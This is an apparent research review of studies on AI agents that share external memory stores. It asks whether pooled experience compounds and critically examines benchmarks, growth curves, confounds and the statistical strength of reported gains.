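# Does experience pooled across AI agents keep compounding? The evidence from 2023 to 2026

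## How agents pool experience and how growth is measured

An AI agent is a language model that acts over several steps in an environment, such as a website or a simulated house, to complete a task. The model that runs the agent is called its backbone, and its weights usually do not change between tasks. An agent that has just searched a whole kitchen for a pan therefore starts its next search without having learned anything from the first. Since 2023, researchers have worked around this by adding a store, an external memory that holds records of past tasks or advice drawn from them. The agent reads from the store before a new attempt, which can improve its performance without changing its weights.

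A store is shared when several agents write to it or read from it. Pooling is attractive because many agents running in parallel gather far more experience than one, and each could use what the others found. A stronger hope is that the experience compounds, meaning that a good store leads to better attempts, which leave better entries (the items in the store), which then improve the next attempts. Many of the relevant studies follow a single agent with a private store, so they offer only indirect evidence about what happens when many agents contribute.

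### One task through the loop

*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) is an early version of the whole loop. In one example, an agent with no stored experience had to cool a pan and put it on a countertop in a text simulation of a house. It looked on the countertops and in the cabinets and drawers, tried to take a pan from a countertop that had none, and failed. The record of what the agent saw, what it did and how the attempt ended is called a trajectory.

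The ExpeL agent collects trajectories on a set of training tasks. After a failure it writes itself a note on what went wrong and tries again, up to three times. Successes and failures both go into the pool. GPT-4 then rewrites the trajectories into general advice, or lessons, a step called consolidation that some other systems skip. GPT-4 receives the current list of lessons along with either a failed and a successful attempt at the same task or a batch of successes at different tasks. It can add a lesson, edit one, or vote one up or down. A new lesson starts with a count of two and is removed if the count reaches zero. Zhao and colleagues added this safeguard because even a successful attempt can contain poor moves.

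For each new task, the agent's prompt includes the full list of lessons and the successful trajectories whose task descriptions are most similar to the new one (at most two in the household tasks). One lesson was that a pan is more likely to be on a stove burner or countertop than in a cabinet or drawer. On the same pan task, the agent with the store went to the stove burners first, found the pan on the second one, cooled it in the fridge and finished. Zhao and colleagues call the lesson a "possible" influence, and their caution is justified because the agent also had retrieved trajectories to imitate. Across the household tasks, the agent's success rate was 40% without the store, 50% with lessons alone, 55% with trajectories alone and 59% with both.

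In ExpeL, the same agent fills and reads the store. Pooling lets other agents read it too, and they can in principle use the entries because these are text or code. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) tried a small version of this in the game Minecraft. They gave a library of programs written by their agent, Voyager, to AutoGPT, a different agent design using the same language model. AutoGPT failed all twelve attempts at four unfamiliar tasks without the library, but succeeded in four of twelve with it. The test had few attempts, and a single agent had written the whole library.

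Gao and Zhang (2024) introduced sharing in both directions with *INMS*, a framework in which three agents write to and read from one pool. In the literary pool, for example, one agent writes limericks, another sonnets and another classical Chinese verse. A scoring model grades each new pair of prompt and answer against a rubric and admits only pairs above a fixed threshold. A retriever, which picks entries for each new query, keeps training as the pool grows. These are agents only in a loose sense, because they answer one prompt instead of acting over many steps. All nine agents in the study did better with retrieved entries than without. However, an agent could retrieve its own earlier answers as well as the other agents', and Gao and Zhang leave separating the two to future work, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from sharing.

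### What an entry looks like

*From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, represents a trajectory as a sequence of observations and actions, τ = ⟨(o₁, a₁), …, (o_T, a_T)⟩. In this form, the pan task is a log: go to stove burner 2, see pan 1, take pan 1, go to fridge 1, and so on to the countertop. The log is accurate but describes only one kitchen. The lesson about where pans tend to be leaves out the details of that kitchen, so it might apply in others. The survey describes this kind of abstraction as compression, in which a set of rules drawn from many similar trajectories is far shorter than the trajectories together.

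A workflow keeps the order of the steps in a task but removes the particulars. In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) prompt a model to find routines that recur across web tasks and to replace specific values with placeholders, so that "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}". One workflow, for a map site, is roughly to fill in the starting point and destination, choose a mode of transport, press the button, and report the distance and time. Here too, a single agent with its own memory works through a stream of tasks. After each task, an evaluator model judges whether the attempt succeeded, and only attempts that pass become workflows for later tasks. The process uses no human labels, so the quality of the stored workflows depends on the evaluator.

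Skills are closer to something an agent can run directly. Voyager stores them as programs with names like craftStoneShovel(). GPT-4 writes a program, the game executes it, and GPT-4 uses the error messages and game feedback to write the next draft. A separate GPT-4 instance checks whether the program completed the task, and if four rounds of writing fail, Voyager moves on to another task. Voyager adds each program that passes to a library, indexed by a description of what it does, and retrieves the five most relevant programs for each new task. Later programs can build on earlier ones, and much of the discussion of compounding began with this feature.

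### The shared test environments

Four simulated environments recur in this literature. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turned a visual household simulator into text. It has six types of chore, with 3,553 training tasks and 134 test tasks set in rooms that don't appear in training. The pan task comes from ALFWorld. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a mock online shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written requests, such as one for black-and-blue sneakers under 90 dollars. Its score gives partial credit for each matching feature, while its success rate counts only complete matches.

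*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) has 30 elementary-school science tasks, such as finding out whether a metal fork conducts electricity, with 7,200 variations in total. Scores run from 0 to 1, with credit for intermediate steps, and the test variations include substances, animals and plants that are not in the training set. WebArena has 812 tasks on five websites, including a shop, a forum and a map service, and checks whether the agent achieved the requested result.

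Studies can use the same benchmark but set it up differently. The WebShop experiments in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) use a catalogue of 1,000 products and 500 test tasks, whereas Zhao and colleagues used 100 WebShop tasks in all. Comparisons within one study are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between studies.

### Growth, levelling off and decline

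Zhao and colleagues open their paper with the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's definition of learning, under which a program learns if its performance improves with experience. The definition doesn't specify whether the gains grow, hold steady or shrink as experience accumulates, which is the question here. Let P(n) be the share of held-out tasks that an agent completes when it reads a store built from n past attempts. Held-out tasks are test tasks that contributed nothing to the store. P(0) is the no-memory baseline, the same agent's score on the same tasks without the store.

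Growth means that P(n) keeps rising as n increases. Levelling off means that P(n) has risen but no longer changes with further experience. Decline means that P(n) falls below a level it had already reached. A store in decline may still be useful. If P(0) is 40%, P(200) is 60% and P(300) is 55%, the last hundred attempts did harm, but the agent is still 15 percentage points above its baseline.

Here n counts attempts, not entries in the store, because the number of entries doesn't always grow in proportion to attempts. *Agent Workflow Memory* ties the size of its store to the variety of routines, so a hundred similar tasks may add very little. ReasoningBank, a later method that keeps reasoning from past episodes, grows quickly with experience, according to the comparison in *Auto-Dreamer* (2026). The backbone model, the test tasks and the limit on steps also have to stay fixed as n changes.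 P(n) leaves out the computation used to build the store, which matters when pooling is compared with separate work at equal total computation.

Most of the early results give only two points on this curve, which is too few to show a trend. ExpeL, for example, reports 40% for P(0) and 59% for P(n) at a single store size. Gao and Zhang came closer to measuring a curve for a pooled store. They held out 40% of their data for testing and scored the agents at five stages as the pool grew. Scores rose, then flattened on several tasks. But the retriever also trained on more data at each stage, so the curve mixes the effect of more entries with the effect of better retrieval.

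Even a proper curve needs careful interpretation near the top of the scale. In this invented example, each step adds 100 attempts to a store, and success changes as follows.

| Stored attempts | Success | Gain in points | Failures left | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | | 50% | |
| 100 | 70% | 20 | 30% | 40% |
| 200 | 82% | 12 | 18% | 40% |
| 300 | 89.2% | 7.2 | 10.8% | 40% |

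Each step removes 40% of the remaining failures. The gains in points still shrink from 20 to 7.2, and a plot would appear to flatten, because scores cannot rise above 100%. If improvement were really levelling off, the share in the last column would fall towards zero. The spacing of the steps also matters. If each step had doubled the store instead of adding 100 attempts, each further 40% reduction would require twice as much experience as the one before.

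Sampling error makes the distinction even harder to draw. One more step in the table would raise success by 4.3 points, to about 93.5%. With 134 test tasks, as in ALFWorld, the standard error on the difference between two independent scores in that range is about 3.4 points, so a store that was still removing 40% of failures at each step could easily appear to have stopped improving.

### When a rising curve counts as compounding

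P(n) can rise without any compounding. For example, a hundred agents with no shared store could each explore a different room and write down where things are. An agent that reads all the notes will do better with each one added because it knows more rooms, even though none of the hundred attempts benefited from any other. The steady 40% in the table could arise this way, from unaided attempts that each cover some of the remaining gaps.

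To show compounding, a study must show that agents produce better entries when they use the store than when they don't. A direct test would start with an existing store and a new set of training tasks. One group of agents would attempt the tasks with the store, and another group, using the same backbone model, would attempt them without it. The experimenter would add each group's new entries to a separate copy of the original store, then give the two enlarged stores to fresh agents and compare their scores on held-out tasks. If the store with the assisted group's entries led to the higher score, the original store would have helped agents gather more useful experience. Both enlarged stores must include the original entries because otherwise the assisted group could win just by repeating what it had read. Growth keeps compounding only if the assisted group's advantage recurs over repeated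 rounds.

The early papers claim compounding more readily than they test it. Wang and colleagues write that composing simple programs into complex ones "compounds" Voyager's abilities. Their closest evidence is a comparison of Voyager with and without its skill library. With the library, Voyager reached wooden tools in 6 rounds of prompting, stone tools in 11, and iron tools in 21. Without it, the figures were 7, 9, and 29. One of the three runs with the library reached diamond tools, and none of the runs without it did. Compounding would predict an advantage that appears only with more advanced tools. Still, each version had only three runs, the spreads for iron tools overlap, and the comparison measures how fast Voyager advanced, not how useful its new entries were to an agent new to the library.

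Wang and colleagues describe a "snowball effect" in workflows. Their agent first learned to find a place by its name on a map site and later built on that routine to look up a place's zip code. This shows one workflow growing out of another, but not that the agent needed the earlier one to produce the later one.

The step from better attempts to better entries has more support. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that an agent answers by searching Wikipedia, Zhao and colleagues compared lessons from single attempts with lessons from attempts that allowed retries. The retries produced more successes, as well as pairs of failure and success to learn from, and the agent that used those lessons scored higher. Retries improved the attempts in that experiment, and it remains untested whether a store improves them enough to have the same effect.

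### Scores that hide the curve

Studies often report something other than P(n), and some of these measures either understate a decline or cannot show it at all. A common substitute is the cumulative success rate, the average over all tasks so far. Suppose an agent solves 60% of its first 200 tasks and 50% of the next 100. It has solved 170 of 300 tasks, a cumulative rate of 56.7%. Its current performance has dropped by 10 percentage points, but the cumulative rate has dropped by only 3.3. A reader who has the cumulative rate at two points can recover the success rate between them by multiplying each rate by its number of tasks, subtracting the earlier result from the later one, and dividing by the number of tasks in between.

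Wang and colleagues plot workflow learning on the map site in this cumulative form. The curve rises over roughly the first 40 tasks and then levels off. The early rise is informative, but the tasks change as the store grows, so a run of easy or hard tasks can look like an effect of memory.

Best-so-far scores have a worse defect, since they cannot fall. In one ExpeL experiment, the agent retried only the household tasks it had failed, and every earlier success stayed in the count. Over three rounds of retries, its success rate rose from 59.0% (79 of 134 tasks) to 64.2% (86 tasks). If the agent had lost the ability to do some of the first 79, the figure would not have changed. Such scores can also rise without any learning. An agent with a fixed chance p of success on each independent try will have solved a share 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ of its tasks after k tries, which for p = 0.5 gives 50%, 75% and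 87.5% after one, two and three tries. Voyager's count of distinct items discovered, which reached 63 after 160 rounds of prompting, also can only rise. It is meaningful that rival agents found far fewer items, but the rising count alone is not evidence that Voyager's later exploration was better than its earlier exploration.

Repeated tasks also inflate gains. If the store already holds a successful attempt at the same task, or at one that differs only in a name or a number, the agent can copy it. This can happen on WebArena because its designers generated many of its tasks from common templates. Wang and colleagues tested for this by running their method on 197 tasks, no two from the same template. On the full benchmark, workflows had raised success from 15.0% to 35.5%, a gain of 20.5 points over a baseline that saw the pages in the same format. On the 197 tasks, success rose from 20.5%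 to 33.2%, or 12.7 points. The full-benchmark gain was about 1.6 times as large, though part of the difference may come from the shorter stream, which gave the store less time to fill, and from a subset that the baseline found easier.

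## Evidence that gains grow with the size of the store

The most direct evidence that a larger shared store helps comes from Kim, He and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*. For each of two environments, ALFWorld and WebArena, they filled a store with trajectories from 35 to 37 producing agents and let 34 consuming agents read from it. The models, nearly all of which played both roles, ranged from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They were not trained together and interacted only through the store.

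### How the shared index works

ExpeL retrieves past tasks whose descriptions resemble the new task's, while Kim and colleagues' agents look for similar moments within a task. Each successful trajectory yields one key-value entry per step. The key is an embedding (a list of numbers that places similar texts close together) of the task description, the previous five steps and what the agent sees at that step. The value is the next five steps, starting with the action the producer took at that point. An agent standing at a closed fridge with a pan to cool can therefore look up what another agent did next in the same position.

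Before each step, the model uses a separate prompt to decide whether a new search is worthwhile, because irrelevant guidance can clutter the context. Each search finds 20 candidate segments, but the agent reads only one. The simplest version picks the segment with the most similar key. The stronger version uses a reranker, a small model trained to rank the 20 segments by how much each is likely to help.

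To train the rerankers, Kim and colleagues needed examples of segments that had helped and segments that hadn't. They first let an agent attempt a training task without the store and recorded the outcome. Then they returned to a random step of that attempt, gave the agent one retrieved segment and let it continue. The segment's marginal utility is the new score minus the old one. Success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so a segment scores +1 if it turned a failure into a success, −1 if it turned a success into a failure, and 0 if the outcome stayed the same. They repeated this for the candidates ranked 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th and 20th by similarity, which gave 3,550 labelled examples in ALFWorld but only 290 in WebArena. The rerankers predict marginal utility from 44 features, including the segment's length and the producer's scores on public benchmarks.

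| Method | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld steps | WebArena success | WebArena steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 47.1% | 11.8 | 18.2% | 22.0 |
| Most similar segment | 55.1% | 11.2 | 20.5% | 20.3 |
| Reranker: small neural network | 58.6% | 11.0 | 20.5% | 19.9 |
| Reranker: LambdaMART | 57.2% | 10.8 | 18.2% | 20.4 |
| Reranker: SVMRank | 64.3% | 10.3 | 20.5% | 20.3 |

The ALFWorld gain is large enough to trust. Each figure averages five runs over 274 test tasks, with a different assignment of tasks to models in each run. If the 1,370 attempts per method were independent, the standard error on a difference would be about 1.9 percentage points, and plain retrieval gained 8.0 points. On WebArena the gain of 2.3 points is two tasks out of 88. Even if the attempts there were independent, the standard error would be about 2.7 points, so the success figures are compatible with no effect.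 The number of steps fell more consistently, since every form of retrieval shortened the attempts.

The table also shows that gains depend on more than the size of the store. SVMRank scored 9.2 points higher than plain retrieval on ALFWorld without adding any entries to the store. That figure slightly overstates the method's benefit because SVMRank was the best of three rerankers on the test tasks, but the other two also beat plain retrieval on ALFWorld.

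### What happens as the index grows

Kim and colleagues then measured success with 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the index. Each larger sample contained the smaller ones and kept the same mix of producers, and they repeated the test with five random draws. On ALFWorld, success rose and the number of steps fell with every increase. On WebArena, the number of steps also fell with every increase, but success dipped at 50% of the index before recovering to 20.9% with the full index.

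Kim and colleagues suggest that a half-full index holds enough entries for a search to return plausible but unhelpful segments, but too few to reliably include a good match. In *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (2026), average success similarly rose from 44.4% without memory to 46.8% with 20 stored experiences, fell to 43.2% with 30, and reached 48.0% with 50. That agent could read only two entries at a time. Changing the number it retrieved brought the score at 30 back to 46.8%, so the useful entries were in the store and the search had missed them. Kim and colleagues' agents read one segment per search, which makes their explanation credible. With 88 tasks, though, each task accounts for 1.1 points, and chance could produce a dip just as easily.

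The ALFWorld curve is the strongest result for growth in a pooled store, but it doesn't follow a population through time. All five points are samples from a finished store of successful trajectories, so even the 10% sample includes entries from the last round of collection. Of the 86,833 segments, 85,615 were in the index before the population began its work. Three of the 34 producers supplied 98.6% of the total, and the largest, with 77.8%, was an older model that ALFWorld's designers had trained specifically for these chores. The growth along the curve was in coverage, the share of situations for which the store holds a useful match, as in the earlier example of the hundred agents that each describe a different room.

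Coverage alone can produce a smooth curve. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) sets out a version of this idea, as part of a hypothesis about how memory scales. Rank the pieces of knowledge that tasks call for from most to least common, and suppose that the i-th piece accounts for a share pᵢ of the demand, proportional to i⁻ˢ, with s greater than 1. A store that holds the K most common pieces leaves this much of the demand uncovered:

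Σ pᵢ (over all i > K) ∝ K^−(s−1)

If s is 1.5, each doubling of the store removes about 29% of the demand still uncovered. The gain per entry keeps shrinking, because the tenth doubling takes 512 times as many new entries as the first. The formula assumes that the agent reliably finds whatever the store holds. It has no term for agents that improve and leave better entries, so a curve of this shape would not be evidence of compounding.

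Some of the ALFWorld evidence favours a varied population over volume. The 31 small producers supplied 31.8% of the segments that agents retrieved, about 23 times their share of the index, and 40.7% when SVMRank selected the segments. Their entries may be better, or they may look more like the consumers' own histories because they come from the same models. Every sample kept the producer mix fixed, so these producers had only about 120 segments at 10% of the index, against roughly 1,200 at full size. Part of the rise could come from these producers' segments, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

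WebArena's index comes closer to one built by a population of agents as they work. It grew from 8,547 segments to 20,102 as agents attempted new training tasks, so more than half of its segments came from that phase. The agents tried each task first without the store and then, from a point partway through, with a retrieved segment, and successes of both kinds were added to the index. The index therefore contains data for the direct test of compounding described earlier, but Kim and colleagues report no such test. WebArena is also the environment where the gain in success is least certain.

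### How far coverage could go

To estimate an upper limit on the gain from retrieval, Kim and colleagues added successful trajectories for the exact test tasks to the store and gave it to one model, GPT-OSS 20B. On ALFWorld, the model solved 20.1% of tasks without retrieval, 34.3% with the ordinary store and 38.7% with the solutions included, so the ordinary store provided about three quarters of the available gain. On WebArena, the figures were 16.6%, 20.0% and 40.4%, so it provided only about a seventh. A larger store might therefore help far more on WebArena than on ALFWorld, but much of the improvement would come from copying solutions to repeated tasks. These results come from single runs and are noisy. In a separate measurement of cost, the same model solved 25.2% of the ALFWorld tasks without retrieval, five points more than here.

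Entries from other types of task can also be useful. When Kim and colleagues restricted the search to other types of chore, ALFWorld success with SVMRank was 59.9%, against 63.1% with the same type only and 64.6% with everything. Other types alone therefore gave nearly three quarters of the full index's gain over the 47.1% baseline. However, the six types have a lot in common. Heating an egg and cleaning a cup both involve searching a room, opening cupboards and carrying an object somewhere, and some test tasks may share room layouts with the training tasks. The result is weaker on WebArena, where tasks are more varied. On the 47 tasks that had a same-type match in the index, success was 29.8% with the full index, 27.7% with the same type and 19.1% with other types. There is no score without retrieval for those 47 tasks, so it is unclear whether entries from other types helped.

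Consumers did not need to learn from stronger models. Across producer-consumer pairs on ALFWorld, the correlation between the producer's lead on public benchmarks and the consumer's gain was only 0.04 with plain retrieval and 0.09 with SVMRank, and neither was statistically significant. Gains varied considerably across pairs, with only 51% showing a positive gain with plain retrieval and 61% with SVMRank. The measure of gain is also rough, because it compares a consumer's score on the tasks where a producer's segment appeared with its baseline on all tasks, and the two sets may differ in difficulty.

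### A single agent that learns from its own successes

Unlike the agent behind the ALFWorld curve, the one in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) uses its store to help gather new experience. The experience belongs to a single agent, which runs on GPT-4o-mini, starts with between 4 and 18 trajectories written by people, and works through a long series of training tasks. It adds every success to its store and retrieves the six or ten most similar examples at each decision. The baseline is the same agent with only the human examples.

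On ALFWorld, 3,500 training tasks raised success on held-out tasks from 73% to 89%. Success rose from 55% to 64% after 4,000 tasks on Wordcraft, a game in which the agent combines elements to make new ones, and from 75% to 79% after 800 tasks on InterCode-SQL, where it writes database queries. These are averages over five runs. On ALFWorld, the store raised success about as much as switching to the more powerful GPT-4o, which scored 88% with the human examples alone.

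All three curves rise quickly and then slow down, with most of the gain in the first quarter of the training tasks. On ALFWorld the slowdown comes very early. The first 100 tasks raised the success rate by 11 points to 84%, and the next 3,400 added only 5 points. The ceiling effect from the previous section doesn't fully explain this, because the share of failures removed also fell. The first 100 tasks eliminated about 41% of the failures, while the next 3,400, which brought the total to 35 times as many tasks, eliminated 31% of those that remained. Sarukkai and colleagues attribute the slowdown to competition between examples. As the store grows, the agent retrieves each new example less often, so that example influences fewer decisions.

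They also describe a positive feedback loop in which stored successes help the agent succeed and so store more. A rough calculation shows that the number of extra entries contributes little to this loop on ALFWorld. An agent that succeeds on 89% of its training tasks adds 89 entries per hundred tasks, and one stuck at 73% adds 73, so the better agent's store grows at most 22% faster. Going from 100 to 3,500 tasks is about five doublings and added five points, or one point per doubling, so 22% more entries would add roughly 0.3 points. The calculation doesn't account for how useful each entry is. The extra successes come from tasks the agent would otherwise have failed, and an example of a hard task may help more than an average one.

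Early entries seem to shape later ones. When the Wordcraft agent started with an empty store, it improved with experience, but after 4,000 tasks it still had not caught up with the version that started with a handful of human examples. The feedback loop may have caused this gap, or the human examples may have helped directly, since they stayed in the store throughout.

Separate runs on identical training tasks produced stores of different quality, and within a run some additions made the agent worse. Sarukkai and colleagues think that chance differences at the start grow as the agent imitates its own habits. To take advantage of the differences between runs, they ran five agents side by side, each with its own store. After 10 tasks, and again each time the number of attempted tasks doubled, they replaced the store of the agent that had recently performed worst with a copy of the best agent's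 store. Selecting whole stores in this way had little effect. Scores rose from 89% to 91% on ALFWorld, fell from 79% to 78% on InterCode-SQL, and did not change on Wordcraft.

Choosing individual examples worked better in two of the three environments. For each training task, Sarukkai and colleagues looked at the successes of all five agents and kept the one that had most often accompanied success when retrieved. This is a modest form of pooling, among copies of one model. It raised the score on Wordcraft from 64% to 72% and on InterCode-SQL from 79% to 81%, and left ALFWorld almost unchanged at 90%. Using both kinds of selection gave 93% on ALFWorld, the best result from any of their ways of building a store. After only 100 training tasks, however, the combination scored 81%, compared with 84% for plain accumulation, probably because there were too few retrievals to judge the examples by.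 Both methods also need five times as many model calls during training, so their gains took more computation.

Other studies of single stores report gains with little or no sign of a ceiling. *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (2026) reports that U-Mem's test accuracy rose from 37.8% to 52.4% as the agent drew on up to 1,000 training tasks. Accuracy did not plateau in that range, but the range is smaller than the 3,500 tasks on ALFWorld. Accuracy fell when the agent read five or ten entries at a time instead of three. *Auto-scaling Continuous Memory for GUI Agent* (2025) addresses that limit by compressing each trajectory into a fixed number of vectors, which take up far less of the prompt than text. It reports that performance rises steadily with both the size of the store and the number of entries retrieved. An automatic pipeline collected more than 100,000 trajectories for about $4,000,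 so the supply of experience need not limit the growth of such a store. But the same model that invented the tasks also judged whether the agent had completed them, so failures it misjudged could enter the store as successes.

### FLEX and the claim of a scaling law

Cai, Guo and colleagues (2025) go further in *FLEX*, claiming "a clear scaling law of experiential growth". In their system, a model attempts a training problem several times while a critic compares its reasoning with the correct answer. An updater then writes the lessons into a library, with separate sections for successful strategies and warnings. It discards duplicates and merges similar entries. Each library comes from one model's experience, and the tasks are mostly self-contained problems, so the models are agents in a looser sense than in ALFWorld.

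The library helps on hard problems. On AIME25, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 50.0% when it worked as an agent without the library and 63.3% with it, a difference of four problems, after learning from just 49 older problems. Libraries also helped models that hadn't produced them. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 66.7% with a library from DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, and DeepSeek rose from 60.0% to 66.7% with either its own library or Claude's. On a chemistry benchmark that asks how to make a given molecule, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 12% to 18% with its own library and to 23% with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude went from 23% to 30% with either its own library or Gemini's. Every transfer that Cai and colleagues report improved the score, although the chemistry test had only 100 problems. Each transfer used a library from a single model, so the results show that one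 model can use another's entries, but not that several models would build a better library together.

The scaling law is based on a different experiment, which used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The model went through the same training set five times while its library grew from 1,001 to 1,904 entries. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 81.2% to 94.2%, and Cai and colleagues call the relationship a strong power law. But from the second pass on, the library contained lessons from the same problems used to score the model. On the test problems, accuracy rose only from 81.3% to 83.3%, compared with 80.8% without a library. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 1.5 points, and it is not certain that test accuracy rose at all as the library grew.

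Another result from repeated passes has the same drawback. *Synergy* (2026) reports that an agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, rose from 60.8% to 83.0% over repeated rounds, with most of the gain by the fifth. The 83.0% is the best score from any round, so it would not reflect a later decline.

A power law for accuracy has the form A = c·nᵇ, where n is the number of entries and b sets how fast accuracy grows. Such a curve can fit any two points exactly, so the test is whether it also predicts points far away. The data run from 1,001 to 1,904 entries, less than one doubling, whereas the scaling laws for training language models span several factors of ten. A power law through the two ends of the training curve gives b ≈ 0.23 and predicts 88.5% accuracy at the midpoint of the range, compared with 87.7% for a straight line and 88.7% for a logarithmic curve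 through the same ends. These predictions are too close for five measurements to show which curve is right. The power law also fails a little beyond the data, because it predicts more than 100% accuracy above about 2,470 entries.

A power law for the failure rate would stay within bounds and match the coverage formula above. Fitted this way, the training figures imply that doubling the library removes 72% of failures, while the test figures imply 11%. Only the 11% estimate applies to new problems, and it depends on the uncertain two-point rise.

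More data of the same kind might not identify the right curve either. *EdgeBench* (2026), which fits curves to agents' progress over time in an environment, found that several S-shaped curves fit the data almost equally well, so the choice depended on which mechanism was most plausible. Cai and colleagues offer no mechanism that would specifically produce a power law. Their library gained 576 entries between the first and second passes and only 64 between the fourth and fifth, as one would expect if a fixed set of problems were running out of new lessons.

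## Evidence that gains grow with the number of contributing agents

Adding agents can keep a store supplied with new lessons, but it usually also adds attempts, and more attempts can raise scores even when one agent makes them all. If N agents make m attempts each, the store draws on n = N × m attempts. A study that raises N while keeping m fixed also raises n, so the extra experience could explain the whole gain. To isolate the effect of the number of agents, a study has to keep n fixed and divide the attempts among more agents.

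With n fixed, more agents could help or hurt. Agents working in parallel fill the store sooner, and agents with different models or tools may solve different tasks and so cover more situations. But agents working at the same time can't read each other's unfinished attempts, so several may make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues kept the mix of producers constant as their index grew, so their ALFWorld curve doesn't show which effect is larger.

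### The same attempts spread over ten agents

Yamanaka, Miyashita and colleagues (2026), in *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI*, came close to holding total experience (n) fixed while comparing ten agents with one. They extended ExpeL so that agents could share trajectories and lessons, and tested it on HotpotQA. Ten agents answered the same 50 questions, each in its own random order, taking turns to answer one question per round. A single ExpeL agent answered 500 questions. The researchers measured the cumulative success rate, averaged over eight runs, and in the ten-agent setup they tracked the agent that went last in each round. The sharing agents reached 0.62 after 50 questions each, while the single agent needed all 500 to reach the same rate.

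Yamanaka and colleagues conclude that sharing reduces the trial and error that each agent has to do, which is a fair description. However, both arrangements used 500 attempts in total. The ten agents learned no more per question than the single agent did, and simply divided the work by ten. (The researchers work at Kioxia, which makes storage devices, and their paper argues for storing much more raw experience.)

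The design almost guarantees this result. The single agent's 500 questions were the same 50 questions repeated ten times, ordered by interleaving the ten agents' lists. In both arrangements, each attempt could draw on every earlier attempt. The last agent in each round was therefore in much the same position as the single agent at its 10th, 20th or 30th question. An average over every tenth point of a curve will be close to the average over all of them. The real benefit of using more agents is speed, which the experiment slightly overstates because agents that started each round together could not have used what the others found in that round.

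The agents could probably also copy answers. By round r, each of the other nine agents has attempted r of the 50 questions, so the chance that at least one of them has already attempted the last agent's current question is

1 − (1 − r/50)⁹

This is 17% in the first round, 61% in the fifth, 87% in the tenth and 99% in the twentieth. Yamanaka and colleagues describe no rule that stops ExpeL from retrieving a peer's success on the same question. The comparison with the single agent is still fair because it had the same opportunity. But the two scores of 0.62 are weak evidence of performance on new questions.

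*FedSkillGit* (2026) shows a similar trade of agents for time. Participants, called clients, propose changes to a shared document of skills, and training stops after two rejected updates in a row. Training took 13 rounds when 10% of the clients took part in each round, 7 with 20%, 4 with 40% and 3 with 50%. This works out to 1.3, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.5 contributions per client, so having more clients in each round shortened training without reducing the total work. Training took longer with a larger population, at 9 rounds for 100 clients compared with 5 for 10, because more proposals overlapped and fewer survived the merge. These figures don't measure the quality of the final document.

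### More agents and more experience at once

In *XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026), accuracy rose steeply with the number of contributing agents. Each agent keeps a private graph of entries from its own successes and failures, and sends a version of each entry to a shared graph without the original task, final answer or full trajectory. The system merges a new entry with an existing one of the same type if the two are sufficiently similar and no other entry is nearly as close a match. For each new task, an agent chooses entries from both graphs based on how similar they are to the task and how well agents did with those entries in their prompts.

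Li and colleagues tested groups of two, four and eight agents on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, document reading and several steps of reasoning. All the agents used the model GPT-5.6 Luna, but half of each group ran on the SmolAgents framework and half on OWL. Each agent learned from 20 questions drawn from a pool of 105. One agent, whose private memory was the same in every condition, then answered 60 held-out questions using the shared graph. Its accuracy was 40.4% with two contributors, 47.2% with four and 55.0% with eight.

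The amount of experience also doubled at each step, from 40 attempts to 80 to 160. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. The missing comparison is two agents with 80 questions each, which would have made as many attempts as eight agents with 20 each.

The number of distinct questions attempted could explain the whole pattern. Because the agents drew their questions independently, some questions came up more than once. The expected number of distinct questions is 105 × (1 − (85/105)ᴺ), which gives about 36, 60 and 86 for the three groups. Accuracy therefore rose by 0.29 points per additional distinct question between the first and second groups, and by 0.30 between the second and third. A single agent that attempted the same questions might have improved at a similar rate.

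The line is also uncertain because the reported accuracy is an unweighted average over three difficulty levels, and the hardest level had only 13 questions. The receiving agent solved two of these with two contributors and four with eight, and those two extra answers account for 5.1 of the 14.6 points gained. If the conditions were independent samples, the standard error on the difference would be about 9 points. Using the same questions throughout probably reduces it, but answers from the same model also vary between runs. In a separate test on 45 questions, accuracy ranged from 46.7% to 57.8% even though the two settings Li and colleagues changed did not affect which entries the agent received. The 60-question test also did not measure the agent's accuracy without memory, so it is unclear whether the two-agent store helped at all.

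A larger comparison on 301 GAIA test questions gives some support for sharing. With three contributing agents, one for each difficulty level, accuracy was 52.2% with both graphs, 50.8% with the shared graph alone and 46.8% with the private graph alone. Without memory it was 48.2%. Li and colleagues write that private experience contributed more, but removing the shared graph lowered accuracy by 5.3 points and removing the private one lowered it by 1.3, which suggests the opposite. The 5.3-point drop amounts to 16 questions, and the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points if the samples were independent. Removing the shared graph also removed most of the experience the agent could read, so the same confound applies.

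*XferAgent* also reports results from agents that attempted the same 165 GAIA questions three times, adding to their stores as they went. The cumulative share solved rose from 56.4% to 67.9% to 74.6%. As with ExpeL's retries, this score counts a question as solved if any attempt so far has succeeded. The agents solved 19 of the 72 remaining questions in the second pass and 11 of the remaining 53 in the third, but some of those successes would have come from simply trying again. Li and colleagues treat these as results on repeated tasks, not as generalisation, and note that their no-memory baseline of 52.1% had only one attempt per question. Only the first pass is therefore a fair comparison with the baseline, and it solved seven more questions.

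### Teams that work on one task together

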